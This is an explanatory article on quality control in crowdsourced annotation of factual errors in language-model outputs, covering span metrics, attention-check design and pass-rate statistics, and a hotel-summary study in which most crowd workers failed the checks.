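# Quality control in crowdsourced annotation of factual errors: attention checks, over-marking and search shortcuts

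## The task: marking factual errors against a source text

Factual error annotation means comparing a text with its source document or data and marking the passages that the source does not support. These unsupported passages are commonly called hallucinations. Researchers began to need a lot of this annotation once language models, the programs behind chatbots and automatic summaries, could write text that reads well even when it is wrong. People do much of the marking by hand, and many of them are crowd workers hired online for an hour or less. The reliability of their marks depends on seemingly trivial details of the task, which can lead two people to mark the same text differently.

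### What the annotator sees and does

An annotator is shown a source, such as a news article, a few web pages or a table of weather readings, and an output, usually a summary or an answer that a language model wrote from that source. The annotator reads both, highlights any stretch of the output that the source does not support (an error span), and picks a category for it from a list. If the output has no errors, the annotator should leave it unmarked.

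Studies sort errors into different categories. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) uses six for short texts about weather, phones and football matches. Three of them concern accuracy. A statement is contradictory if it conflicts with the source, not checkable if the source neither supports nor contradicts it, and misleading if it is technically true but leaves out something important or distorts the context. The other three cover faults of style (incoherent, repetitive) and any remaining errors (other). *Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025), a study of hotel summaries, keeps only the accuracy categories. *RAGTruth* (2024), a large collection of annotated answers and summaries, separates conflicts with the source from baseless additions and splits each group into evident and subtle cases. For example, a wrong number is an evident conflict,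 while replacing a term with one that has different implications is a subtle conflict.

In an invented example, the source text reads: "The Harbour Museum occupies a former customs house. It opens from Tuesday to Sunday. Entry is free on the first Sunday of the month and costs £8 on other days." A model summarizes it as: "The museum fills an old customs building. It opens every day. Entry is free. The café serves lunch." Two annotators, A and B, mark the summary for factual errors, and A marks it as the guidelines require.

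| Statement in the output | Relation to the source | A's mark | B's mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| The museum fills an old customs building. | Correct paraphrase | none | "old customs building", not checkable |
| It opens every day. | Contradictory: Monday is missing from the opening days | "every day", contradictory | "opens every day", contradictory |
| Entry is free. | Misleading: true on one Sunday a month | "Entry is free", misleading | "Entry is free", contradictory |
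| The café serves lunch. | Not checkable: the source mentions no café | "The café serves lunch", not checkable | none |

B has marked a correct paraphrase and missed the error about the café. B's label for "Entry is free" is easier to defend, since the source gives a price of £8 and the line between misleading and contradictory is rarely clear.

Guidelines try to settle such cases in advance. Kasner and colleagues told annotators to accept a rounded temperature in place of the exact one, to ignore subjective praise such as "a lightweight smartphone", and to skip anything they were unsure about. That last rule presumably reduces false marks but leaves some errors unmarked. Guidelines conflict on how long a marked span should be. Kasner and colleagues asked for the longest continuous span, covering the whole fact rather than just the wrong word. Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021), in *Is GPT-3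 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, asked for the smallest, because researchers can widen a narrow mark afterwards but cannot narrow a wide one. However, *Enoki* (2026), which presents an automatic error detector, notes that annotators frequently mark correct words around the error as well.

### Faithful to the source, or true in the world

The annotator should mark the statement that the museum has a café, even though it may well be true, because the source doesn't support it. Researchers use "faithfulness" to mean that the source supports a statement, and distinguish it from "factuality", which means that the statement is true in the world.

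In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) defined what counted as an error in one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles. An error was intrinsic if the summary misrepresented material from the article, and extrinsic if it added material that the article lacked. Paraphrases, and anything a reader could infer from the article, did not count as errors. One of the articles, about the choice of a candidate for mayor of London, never gives the year of the election. A summarisation model and the BBC journalist who summarised the article both wrote "2016", which was correct but not supported by the article.

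Maynez and colleagues were inclined to accept such additions when they are true and improve the summary, though they found no consensus on this in the field. Few statements in their data would have qualified, because over 90% of the extrinsic additions were false. That figure describes the summarisers of 2020 and is a poor guide to current models, since models with more general training already had the highest share of true additions.

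Whether annotators may use outside sources depends on whether they are judging truth or faithfulness to the source text. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) labels truth. Its annotators compared 900 answers with reference answers and could consult outside sources when the references did not settle a claim. Kasner and colleagues wanted faithfulness, so they told annotators to skip a fact if tempted to look it up on Google or ask ChatGPT. Outside knowledge can lead annotators to miss faithfulness errors. Someone who has eaten lunch in the museum café, for example, may not mark a sentence about it that the source does not support.

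### What the labels are for

Researchers use the finished marks to compare models. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports error rates on the question-answering part of RAGTruth ranging from 4.4% of responses for GPT-4 to 51.2% for Llama-2-7B, both long since superseded. It counts a response as erroneous if it has at least one mark of any kind. A single false mark therefore makes a correct response count as erroneous, which inflates the error rate more for the better model. If annotators put a false mark on one correct response in twenty, a true rate of 4.4% would appear as about 9%, and 51.2% as about 54%.

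The marks are also used to test and train programs that detect errors automatically. In *SHAM-Bench*, Huang and Lane (2026) pooled 6,461 outputs from six human-annotated datasets and scored seven detectors against the human marks. Other teams train detectors on the marks, as *LettuceDetect* (2025) does with RAGTruth, which has 18,000 annotated examples. Huang and Lane found that detectors tend to reproduce the frequency of errors in their training data. One detector whose training examples contained errors 96% of the time flagged far too much on datasets where errors are rare. Detectors trained on the work of annotators who mark too much can therefore be expected to do the same.

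### Crowd workers and experts

Most large annotation projects recruit through a platform. On Prolific, which caters mainly to researchers, and Amazon Mechanical Turk, a general marketplace for small online tasks, the researcher posts a task at a set price and restricts it to people with, for example, a given first language and a good record. Strangers complete the work, often within hours. On Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, a client chooses individuals, can interview them, and can keep them on for weeks.

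Crowd workers do these tasks quickly. Kasner and colleagues paid Prolific workers about $0.50 per output, and the workers took a little over two minutes on each. Dou and colleagues had Mechanical Turk workers mark more than 41,000 spans in paragraphs written by people and by language models. They paid $3.50 per paragraph, and workers took a median of three and a half minutes on each.

Expert annotators spend more time on each text. Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles*, wanted spans marked with eighteen propaganda techniques. They judged that the scheme would take a crowd too long to learn, and they had seen in early trials that the average crowd annotator could not set personal opinions aside, so they used a company of professional annotators. Two people marked each article separately, then met with a third to agree on a final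 version. The work took 395 hours for 451 articles, or about 53 minutes each. Before those meetings, the professionals also disagreed a good deal, mostly because one had overlooked a passage that the other had found. Checking a summary against its source needs fewer categories, which is one reason researchers hope a crowd can do it.

### Recording and comparing marks

Kasner and colleagues write each mark as four values ⟨s, e, c, r⟩: the start and end positions of the span, its category, and an optional reason. A's first mark on the museum output is ⟨52, 60, contradictory, "closed on Mondays"⟩, with positions counted in characters from the beginning of the output. The annotation of an output is a possibly empty set of such marks. LettuceDetect reproduces a real mark from RAGTruth, in which the span is "highest 75%", the category is evident conflict, and the reason given is that the source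 has "lowest 75% or highest 25%". Reasons help whoever checks the work later, but they take time to write, and Kasner and colleagues did not ask their crowd workers for them.

With a trusted set of marks as the reference, precision is the share of marked spans that are real errors, and recall is the share of real errors that the annotator marked. Two people rarely highlight exactly the same characters, so Da San Martino and colleagues gave partial credit for overlap:

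- precision = the average, over the annotator's marks, of the fraction of each mark's characters that the reference also marks
- recall = the average, over the reference marks, of the fraction of each mark's characters that the annotator also marks
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The soft version of the score ignores categories. With A as the reference, B's "opens every day" has 15 characters, of which A's "every day" covers 9, so it earns 0.6. "Entry is free" matches exactly and earns 1, while "Old customs building" earns 0. Precision is therefore 1.6 ÷ 3, or 0.53. B covers all of A's first two marks and none of the third, so recall is 2 ÷ 3, or 0.67, and F1 is 0.59. The hard version gives credit only where the categories also agree, so "Entry is free" earns 0. Precision falls to 0.2, recall to 0.33 and F1 to 0.25. The gap between the two F1 scores reflects disagreement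 about the errors' categories rather than their location. Taking B as the reference would swap precision and recall but leave F1 unchanged.

The results would look much worse without partial credit. When Huang and Lane asked GPT-5-mini to find errors, its marks overlapped with 75% of the 10,066 spans that people had marked, but where the boundaries differed, they differed by more than twenty words on average.

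Precision also depends on how common errors are, so it is useful to report it with the false-alarm rate, which is the share of correct statements that an annotator marks as errors. Suppose 100 statements contain 10 errors, and an annotator marks 8 of the errors and 9 of the 90 correct statements. Recall is 80% and the false-alarm rate is only 10%, but precision is 47% because 9 of the 17 marks are wrong.

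Cohen's kappa, which is used in other kinds of annotation, measures how often two annotators agree on the same items, corrected for the agreement expected by chance. It needs a fixed list of items that both have labelled. Free spans don't provide one because each annotator decides how many spans there are and where they begin. Designers can create a list by dividing the text into sentences or words. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), annotators gave every sentence one of four labels (supported, contradicted, not mentioned, supplementary). Kappa would suit that design, but the labels don't show where in the sentence an error is. If each word is an item instead, a twenty-word highlight counts as twenty separate agreements or disagreements.

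The gamma score is the usual substitute when annotators choose where spans start and end. It finds the best pairing between two sets of marks, measures how far the paired marks differ in position and category, and compares that difference with what chance would produce. A perfect match scores 1, chance scores about 0, and there is no lower limit. Unlike F1, gamma can credit nearby marks that don't touch. Both scores tend to be low even among people who know the task well. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, seven of the paper's own researchers marked the same twelve outputs, and their average agreement was an F1 of 0.44 and a gamma of 0.40.

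Neither measure copes with outputs that carry no marks. F1 is built from marks alone, so an output that both annotators rightly leave blank adds nothing to it. Computed for that output by itself, precision and recall are zero divided by zero. Da San Martino and colleagues set them to zero by convention, which would give perfect agreement the worst possible score. Gamma is undefined as soon as one of the sets is empty. These are not rare cases, given that crowd workers left 29% of the outputs in Kasner and colleagues' data unmarked. Kasner and colleagues therefore added a score for outputs where at least one annotator marks nothing:

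empty-set score = 1 ÷ (1 + the number of marks the other annotator made)

A and B both marked spans in the museum text, so the score does not apply to them there. If the output had been only its first sentence, A would have marked nothing and B one span, for a score of 1 ÷ 2, or 0.5. If neither had marked anything, the score would be 1. An annotator who marked nothing in the full text would score 1 ÷ 4, or 0.25, when compared with A, who marked three spans.

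### Three ways the work goes wrong

Researchers often mix attention checks, which are items with a known answer, into the real items to see whether annotators are doing the work, and sometimes most annotators fail them. Some annotators also over-mark, highlighting text that contains no error, perhaps because they have misunderstood what counts as one. Long sources cause a third problem, because an annotator has to read the whole source to be sure it never mentions something. Many take a search shortcut by looking for a keyword, skimming, or giving up after a few minutes, and then report the fact as missing. A search shortcut could explain B's mark on the customs building, because a keyword search of the source for "building" finds nothing.

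## A hotel-summary study in which 76% of annotators failed the checks

Schmidtová and colleagues ran into all three problems when they paid crowd workers to check hotel summaries at trivago, a hotel-search company. In their July 2025 preprint, they reported that only 24% of workers passed the attention checks, so 76% failed. In the version published that November, they gave the pass rate as 33%, which is still low enough to cast doubt on most of the annotations.

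### Set-up and precautions

A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, generated "highlights", short texts that each present an attractive feature of a hotel, based on its description. Highlights are partly advertising, so the researchers accepted praise such as "a local gem" even when the description didn't support it. Annotators marked three kinds of error: not checkable, misleading and incorrect. The "incorrect" category covered contradictions of the description and severe mistakes such as a wrong place or number.

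The researchers recruited 124 native English speakers from the UK and the US through Prolific, all with approval rates above 90%. Each person judged eight real highlights and two attention checks. This gave 992 judgments of the real highlights, two for each of the 496, with one from an annotator in group A and one from an annotator in group B. The groups' instructions differed only in the wording of the box to tick when a highlight was clean, and the researchers found no significant difference that they could attribute to that wording.

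The researchers ran three pilots to test the guidelines and gauge the mental effort and time needed. They put short and long descriptions into separate campaigns so that workers saw a realistic time estimate. Everyone earned £8 an hour, plus £4.60 an hour if they passed the checks. The whole exercise cost nearly £800. Few teams report this much care. In *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues (2025) surveyed 64 human evaluations of hallucinations and found that 22 reported some form of quality assurance and only five reported more than one form.

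### Results of the two checks

In the planted-error check, the highlight for a Dubai hotel a short walk from the Mall of the Emirates described views across the Hudson River to New Jersey and Liberty Island. Of the annotators, 76% marked an error there, but only 39% gave it the right category, "incorrect". The clean check used a highlight that the researchers had confirmed was free of errors, and 51% of annotators left it unmarked. About 41 annotators (33%) passed both checks.

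More people therefore failed by marking correct text than by missing the Hudson River. If marking any error was enough to pass the first check, the three percentages also show how the failures combined:

| | Left the clean highlight unmarked | Marked the clean highlight |
|---|---|---|
| Marked the planted error | 33% | 43% |
| Missed the planted error | 18% | 6% |

On this reading, 43% of those who caught the planted error left the clean highlight alone, compared with 75% of those who missed it. That would suggest workers differed in how readily they marked things, not just in how carefully they read. However, the researchers do not say whether a pass also required the right category. If it did, the pattern reverses, and people who passed the first check were much more likely to pass the second. They also give 33% as the pass rate for the easy check alone elsewhere in the paper, which matches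 neither of their other figures for it.

A larger share of annotators passed in an earlier campaign on 120 highlights written by the older model PaLM 2. Thirty people judged each highlight as a whole, choosing between no error, hallucination, contradiction or both. The only attention check contained a very prominent error. After the researchers removed everyone who failed it, 19 to 22 judgments per highlight remained, a pass rate of 63% to 73%. At that rate, 40% to 54% of people would pass two independent checks, so adding a second check explains part of the drop to 33%. The later workers were, if anything, slightly better at catching an obvious error, but the clean check, which the earlier campaign did not have, lowered their pass rate.

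### Why the researchers could not discard the failures

Losing a third of thirty judgments still leaves about twenty. With only two judgments per highlight, the same policy would have emptied much of the dataset. If the 33% who passed were spread at random over the 496 highlights, then:

- both annotators passed on 0.33² = 11% of highlights, or about 54
- exactly one passed on 2 × 0.33 × 0.67 = 44%, or about 219
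- neither passed on 0.67² = 45%, or about 223

Filtering out annotators who failed the checks would have left nearly half of the highlights with no annotations, and only 54 with annotations from two people to compare. At the preprint's pass rate of 24%, 6% of highlights would have kept both annotators and 36% would have kept one. The researchers would have needed about three times as many workers, at a cost of roughly £2,400, to get two passing annotators for every highlight. They kept all the annotations because they could not annotate enough highlights in-house, and acknowledged that the data were noisy.

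### The audit of marked spans

Experts at the company then examined 60 of the error spans, 20 from each category. They found no error in 32 of them. Another 13 were errors that a customer was unlikely to complain about, 13 might prompt a complaint, and 2 could lead to a demand for compensation or damage the company's reputation.

The audit gives a false share of 53% (32 of 60 spans), but with so few spans the 95% interval runs from about 41% to 65%. The figure also can't be applied to the whole dataset, because the categories were not equally common. Incorrect marks made up a third of the audit but only about 15% of the category marks in the full data. The researchers do not break the 32 down by category, so reweighting could move the overall figure anywhere from 39% to 69%, before allowing for sampling error.

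The experts treated "no business impact" and "no actual error" as the same thing, so their standard may also have differed from the annotators'. A worker could have followed the instructions by marking a trivial but unsupported detail and still ended up among the 32.

Even so, false marks on this scale change the headline result. The annotators left 58% of highlights unmarked, which implies that 42% contain an error. If 53% of the marks were false and fell at random, only a fifth to a quarter of highlights would contain a real, marked error.

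Errors that nobody marked would push the figure back up, but they can't be found by auditing only marked spans. The researchers expected acceptable recall because 76% of workers had caught the planted error, but that was a single, obvious case. On short descriptions, about 28% of one group's marks overlapped with the other's, which suggests lower recall. If 47% of marks were real errors, and every overlap fell on a real one, each group found at most about 60% of the real errors that the other had marked. This estimate is rough because it depends on the small audit.

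### Agreement between people and with models

Schmidtová and colleagues also had three language models mark the same highlights. The table shows how many of the 496 each annotator left unmarked and how many had at least one mark in each category. A highlight can count under more than one category.

| Annotator | Unmarked | Not checkable | Misleading | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 288 | 87 | 98 | 39 |
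| Group B | 287 | 118 | 85 | 30 |
| Gemma 3 | 347 | 11 | 96 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | 21 | 172 | 121 | 199 |
| o3-mini | 492 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The two human groups often marked different things, although their results in the first column are almost identical. Their soft F1, which ignores categories, was 0.34 on long descriptions and 0.28 on short ones. When the categories also had to match, it fell to 0.20 and 0.11. The seven researchers in Kasner and colleagues' study reached 0.44 without categories, though on different texts. *HotelCheckSpan* (2026), a faithfulness benchmark, also documents that agreement about whole examples can hide disagreement about spans.

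GPT-4o marked 96% of the highlights, often with nonsensical reasons. The researchers tried a more lenient prompt, with an example of a correct highlight and an instruction to accept rounded numbers and stronger adjectives, but the model marked even more. o3-mini caught the planted error that a quarter of the workers missed, but it marked only four highlights in all, accurately. Both models are long superseded, but o3-mini's result is still a useful warning that an annotator can pass an attention check and then find almost nothing in the real items.

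Schmidtová and colleagues report that no model agreed with people as well as the two human groups agreed with each other, but this is true only for the long descriptions. On the short ones, GPT-4o's soft F1 was 0.27 with group A and 0.29 with group B, about the same as the 0.28 between the groups. With categories included, GPT-4o agreed with group A better than group B did (0.15 against 0.11). This mainly shows how low the human baseline was, since GPT-4o over-marked so much that its scores are hard to read as a success.

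The poor labels may also have affected the tests of automatic metrics. In the earlier campaign, a count of words shared by the highlight and the description had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the share of people who saw no error. With the new span marks, the correlation was 0.17. The researchers attributed the drop to the coarser scale, because each highlight could be marked by zero, one or two annotators. False marks would also weaken the correlation, and the highlights came from a different model.

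### Why workers marked correct text

Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that workers took a search shortcut, marking a fact as an error when they could not quickly find it in a long description, even though the instructions had encouraged them to search with Ctrl+F. This is plausible, but the researchers report no data on reading times or search behaviour that would test it.

Their evidence for the search explanation is that over-marking was worse in group B, which they link to the length of the source. But both groups worked on both short and long descriptions, so a difference between the groups is weak evidence about the effect of length. Agreement was higher on the long descriptions, which doesn't support the search explanation but doesn't rule it out, because two annotators can miss the same fact in a long text.

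The audit also suggests that failed searches don't explain all the false marks. A worker who couldn't find a fact would naturally label it "not checkable", but the experts examined only 20 marks with that label, so at least 12 of the 32 false marks had one of the other two labels. Some workers may have failed to find a fact and then picked the wrong label, but misreading and unclear rules are at least as likely.

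The rules were unclear about promotional language. They defined "not checkable" to include subjective qualities such as quietness, and no written rule exempted praise. Workers had to infer that exemption from a worked example in which a restaurant's "vibrant flavors" went unmarked. Another example classed "15-minute drive" as not checkable because the source gave distances but no driving speed. A worker who was equally strict about every highlight would have marked a lot.

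The "misleading" category was even vaguer. Its definition included the question of whether an attraction 10 km away is "close", but didn't answer it. Reiter (2025), in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, uses this case to argue that many statements cannot be sorted cleanly into hallucinations and non-hallucinations. In the earlier campaign, too, people agreed more about blatant errors than about ambiguous ones, such as whether "pool" meant a swimming pool or a pool table. Some of the disagreement between groups A and B may therefore reflect real ambiguity rather than careless work. At best, about half of those who caught the planted error chose the intended category. "Not checkable" was a defensible choice, since a description of a Dubai hotel would not normally mention the Hudson River.

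### The researchers' conclusion

In the preprint, Schmidtová and colleagues concluded that tasks like this do not suit crowd workers. In the published version, they say only that other approaches may give better value when a task is difficult. They suggest having more people annotate fewer outputs, much as in their earlier campaign, or keeping a list of trusted annotators who have passed several qualification tasks.

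They did not test either alternative on these highlights, and no experts annotated the full set, so the results cannot separate the workers' weaknesses from the difficulty of the task. *How (Not) to Find Errors in LLM Outputs* (Dušek, 2026), a talk by one of the study's authors, gives some reason to think the task was hard. In a related comparison, only about half of the spans marked by carefully chosen annotators were correct.

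## Designing attention checks and reading the pass rate

A worker can fail an attention check by not reading, by finding the task too hard, or by giving a reasonable answer that the designer did not expect. The 24% pass rate that Schmidtová and colleagues first reported could reflect any of these. How much can be learned from a pass rate depends on the kind of check, the rule for passing it, and what else the researchers recorded.

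### Kinds of check

An instruction check tells the annotator which answer to give, so anyone who reads the text can pass. Daniel Oppenheimer, Tom Meyvis and Nicolas Davidenko introduced it to survey research in 2009 as the "instructional manipulation check", to find participants who skipped the instructions. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues paid Prolific workers to judge whether German TikTok comments were hostile to immigrants, and mixed in items that told the workers which answers to select. In a span task, the equivalent would be a sentence in the output asking the annotator to highlight a certain word.

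Instruction checks show whether people are reading, but not whether they can do the task. Hakimi and colleagues removed one worker who passed the checks but agreed too little with the others about which comments were hostile (an average kappa of 0.13). The six remaining workers passed every check in the main round but agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.43, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

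A planted-error check is closer to the real task, but how close depends on the error. *UniSumEval* (2024), a collection of 2,025 annotated summaries, put a random summary sentence into each fact-checking task, and workers had to label it as false. They could often do this from its topic alone. In the earlier museum example, "The museum fills an old fire station" would be a harder test because it reads naturally and workers would have to check the source to see that it is wrong. Neither kind of planted error detects workers who mark correct text as false.

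Clean checks detect false marks, but they are hard to build. The designer has to be sure the source supports every detail and the guidelines permit every phrase, since a single debatable adjective can make a mark defensible. Clean checks also miss idle workers, who pass by marking nothing.

Researchers can also hide an ordinary output that experts have already annotated. It contains both errors and correct text, so they can calculate a worker's precision and recall, including on subtle errors. Some projects hide known-answer claims even in work for PhD-level experts. The drawbacks are the cost of expert annotation and disagreements among the experts who provide it. Researchers can score only the passages where those experts agree, but these tend to be easier.

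The table shows how four kinds of worker would do if a planted-error check required only that some mark touch the error.

| Worker | Planted-error check | Clean check | Hidden item with expert answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks everything | Passes | Fails | Full recall, low precision |
| Marks nothing | Fails | Passes | Zero recall |
| Marks only glaring errors | Passes if the error is glaring | Passes | High precision, low recall |
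| Reads carefully | Usually passes | Usually passes | High on both |

Using both planted-error and clean checks also limits how often a worker can pass by guessing. A worker who ignores the content and marks a share *p* of outputs at random passes two planted-error checks with probability *p*², which approaches 100% if they mark nearly everything. With one check of each kind, the probability is *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 25%. With two of each kind, it is at most about 6%.

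### Checks in machine-translation evaluation

Machine translation researchers have built attention checks into span marking. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method of the same name (ESA), in which annotators highlight the errors in a translation, rate each one as minor or major, and then score the whole segment from 0 to 100. To check attention, the researchers replaced part of a translation with the same number of random words. In their example, the end of "He postponed the meeting again yesterday" became "squirrels tense". Each annotator saw both the original and the corrupted version within a batch of 100 segments.

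When annotators see both the original text and a version corrupted with random words, the original can contain errors, because the check measures whether they treat the corrupted version as worse. Someone who highlights everything marks the random words but treats both versions the same, so the comparison exposes over-marking as well as inattention. However, annotators may recognise the repeated text and guess that it is a test.

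The pass rate depended heavily on what counted as a pass. The annotators, who were translators and bilingual speakers, gave the corrupted version a lower score in 86% of cases but highlighted the random words in only 56%. In at least 30% of cases, they lowered the score without highlighting the random words. Some of those lower scores may be due to chance, but many annotators probably noticed the random words and thought a low score was enough, and a check based only on highlighting would have failed them.

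Kocmi and colleagues ran the same checks with Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), an older and more detailed method that also asks annotators to classify each error. MQM annotators highlighted the random words in 76% of cases. MQM calculates the score from the marks, subtracting five points for a major error and one for a minor error, so annotators can penalise an error only by marking it. Most factual-error tasks don't ask annotators for an overall score either, so the 76% is a better guide for them than the 56%. The MQM annotators were also professionals with experience of the method, so the gap may partly reflect skill.

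*AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, 2024) is a follow-up in which an AI system highlighted likely errors in advance for professional translators to correct. The checks again used random words, which the researchers left unhighlighted to see whether people were just accepting the suggestions. The translators marked 71% of these words, compared with 56% under plain ESA, but they gave the corrupted version a lower score in 76% of cases, compared with 86% under plain ESA. The average of three measures (the score, the number of spans and the mark on the planted error) was 69% with AI help and 65% without, a small difference overall.

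Random words are of limited use as a model for factual-error checks because an annotator can spot them without looking at the source. A fluent sentence that adds an unsupported fact would be a better planted error, because the annotator would have to consult the source to find it. It would also have a clear correct answer under the guidelines in *Contrastive ESA* (2026), a newer version of ESA in which annotators compare several translations at once. Those guidelines require annotators to highlight any unsupported extra text and label it as a major error.

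### How obvious, how much overlap, how many

Missing an obvious planted error is fair evidence that an annotator wasn't reading, and so a reasonable ground for withholding a bonus. Subtle planted errors are more useful for estimating how many real errors annotators will overlook, but missing one may only show that the task is difficult. A project that wants to check attention and estimate missed errors therefore needs to plant both obvious and subtle ones.

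The designer also has to decide how closely a mark must match the planted error. When Kocmi and colleagues compared spans across methods, they counted an overlap of a single character as a match. In an attention check, that rule would pass anyone who highlights the whole text. A designer could instead require at least half of a mark to fall on the error. In the museum summary, the error "every day" takes up 9 of the 99 characters, so a mark on the whole summary would fail, with 9% of its characters on the error, while a mark on "opens every day" would pass, with 60%. The threshold should suit the guidelines, because annotators who have been told to highlight the whole fact will include some correct words. Requiring the right category as well is much stricter, since only about half of the hotel-study workers who marked the planted error chose the intended category.

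Even careful people miss things, so every rule rejects some of them. An annotator who catches each planted error 90% of the time passes two checks out of two with probability 0.9² = 81%. Nearly one careful annotator in five would fail. Using four checks and allowing one miss is much more forgiving:

P(at least 3 of 4) = 0.9⁴ + 4 × 0.9³ × 0.1 = 0.656 + 0.292 = 95%

A more forgiving rule also lets through more careless workers. The table compares the careful annotator with one who catches each planted error half the time.

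| Rule | Careful annotator passes | Careless annotator passes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 81% | 25% |
| At least 3 of 4 | 95% | 31% |
| 4 of 4 | 66% | 6% |
| At least 8 of 10 | 93% | 5% |

If 70 workers in 100 are careful and 30 are careless, requiring workers to pass both of two checks removes about 13 careful workers and 22 or 23 careless ones, so more than a third of those removed would have done good work. Requiring three passes out of four would remove about 4 careful workers and 21 careless ones. Removing both fewer careful workers and more careless ones requires more checks.

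Percentage thresholds can be stricter than they look when there are few checks. Hakimi and colleagues required a pass rate of at least 80% and removed one worker who had passed two checks out of three. With three checks, an 80% threshold requires passing all of them, so a careful annotator who passes each check with probability 90% would fail 27% of the time. Instruction checks are easier than planted errors, so 97% may be more realistic, but the annotator would still fail 9% of the time. The strictness also jumps as the number of checks changes. At 90% per check, the annotator would pass 92% of the time with five checks, where the threshold allows one miss, but only 66% of the time with four, where it allows none.

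These calculations assume that the checks are independent. That assumption is wrong if all the checks share a flaw, such as an ambiguous rule about what counts as an error. A worker who misreads the rule will fail all of them, and adding more checks of the same kind will not help.

### Where checks sit and what failure costs

Early checks let researchers stop inattentive workers before they have labelled much, while later ones catch people who get tired or start to rush. Hakimi and colleagues used more frequent checks in the early rounds, with about 10 per 100 items in the qualification round, 5 in the pilot and 3 in the main round, and at least two per worker in each. *UniSumEval* instead put checks in every fact-checking task, so each submission included evidence of whether the worker was paying attention.

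Workers should not be able to predict where the attention check will appear. *An Exploration of Post-Editing Effectiveness in Text Summarization* (2022) collected 1,200 evaluations of summaries from 113 workers. It used a random summary as its check and shuffled the order of the summaries. It also released the work in batches, so that workers who failed one batch could be excluded from the next.

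Checks can influence the work that follows them. Zouhar and colleagues' annotators accepted 84% of the AI system's suggestions in the document just before a check and 73% in the document just after, presumably because they had seen the system miss something obvious. A glaring planted error might similarly make annotators more suspicious of the next few correct texts. Researchers can test for this by comparing the number of marks on real items before and after each check.

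| Project | Kind of check | How many | What failure led to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidtová and colleagues | One planted error, one clean text | 2 of 10 items | No bonus; labels kept |
| *UniSumEval* | Random sentence to label as false | In every fact-checking task | Submission rejected |
| Zouhar and colleagues | Random words in a translation | 12 per 100 segments | Used to compare methods |
| Hakimi and colleagues | Instruction to select given answers | About 10, 5 and 3 per 100 items | Removal below 80% in the qualification round |
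| *An Exploration of Post-Editing Effectiveness in Text Summarization* | Random summary to rate | Among the summaries to rate | Answers discarded; no further work |

Attention checks add proportionally more to the cost of a short session. Four checks would take up a third of a session with eight real items, but only 4% of a session with 96. Projects that give each person more work can therefore judge each person more reliably for the same money.

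The penalty should match the strength of the evidence. Withholding a bonus costs a careful worker some money, but researchers can still decide separately whether to use the labels. Rejecting a submission on Mechanical Turk also damages the worker's approval rating, which can cut off future work. A rule that requires workers to pass both of two checks would penalize 19% of careful workers.

Giving workers a warning and a second chance is fairer and adds few checks. Suppose a worker who fails one of two checks gets a warning and two more checks, and has to pass both. The careful annotator now stays with probability 0.81 + 0.18 × 0.81 = 96%, and the careless one with probability 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 38%. Careful annotators would see an average of 2.4 checks. The calculation ignores any effect of the warning, which might persuade some careless workers to read properly.

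### What a low pass rate can mean

False rejection alone cannot explain a pass rate like the hotel study's. If all the workers had been careful and had passed each of the two checks 90% of the time, 81% would have passed both. A rate far below that suggests many workers were inattentive, the task was too hard for them, or the check was faulty. More than one of these may be true, but each produces different patterns in the data.

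| Evidence | Inattention | Task too hard | Faulty check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on the item | People who fail are much faster | People who fail take as long or longer | Little difference |
| Pass rate by source length | Low even for short sources | Falls as sources get longer | Low for one check at any length |
| Experts on the same check | Pass easily | Pass, but need time or training | Fail or disagree |
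| Agreement on real items | Lower among people who failed | Low among everyone | Similar whether people passed or failed |

Time is the easiest evidence to collect, since annotation software can record it automatically, but it is also easy to misread. Kocmi and colleagues found that annotators took breaks lasting from minutes to hours, so they relied on medians. Annotators also got faster with practice, by about 0.17 seconds per segment under ESA. If that continued over 100 segments, it would add up to 17 seconds, half the typical time of 34 seconds. Researchers should therefore compare people at the same point in the task. Unusual timing also does not prove misconduct. A group of psychologists had suggested that unusual response times in one of their Prolific datasets indicated bots. A reply, *Online behavioral studies are safe for now*, disputed this, and in *Online behavioral studies are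 vulnerable to agentic AI* the group conceded that the timing evidence was insufficient.

Comparing pass rates by source length requires similar planted errors in short and long sources, and workers randomly assigned to each. A steep drop on long sources would suggest that people can recognise an error but struggle to find the relevant passage. Long sources are also tedious, so inattention may increase with length, and the pass rates are best read alongside the time data. If people who fail on long sources spent several minutes searching, they probably weren't careless.

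Expert performance is the most direct test of a check, and a designer can measure it before launch by giving the check to a few colleagues without telling them the answer. In a related example from survey research, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) gave 211 people, in person, twelve tests meant to distinguish people from AI systems. More than 16% of these people failed some of the tests. Without that comparison, the researchers could have mistaken a confusing question for evidence of AI use. Similarly, when half the crowd fails a clean check, a designer without expert results could mistake a confusing check for poor work by the annotators.

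Unclear instructions can be mistaken for a hard task or a faulty check. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had three PhD students, 165 crowd workers and 13 language models classify texts from 14 political science studies, using the same written rules. The three groups disagreed most about the same texts, and making an unclear set of rules more specific increased agreement among people. This suggests that ambiguity causes many apparent mistakes. But crowd workers agreed with the students substantially less than the language models did, so ambiguity doesn't explain all of the disagreement.

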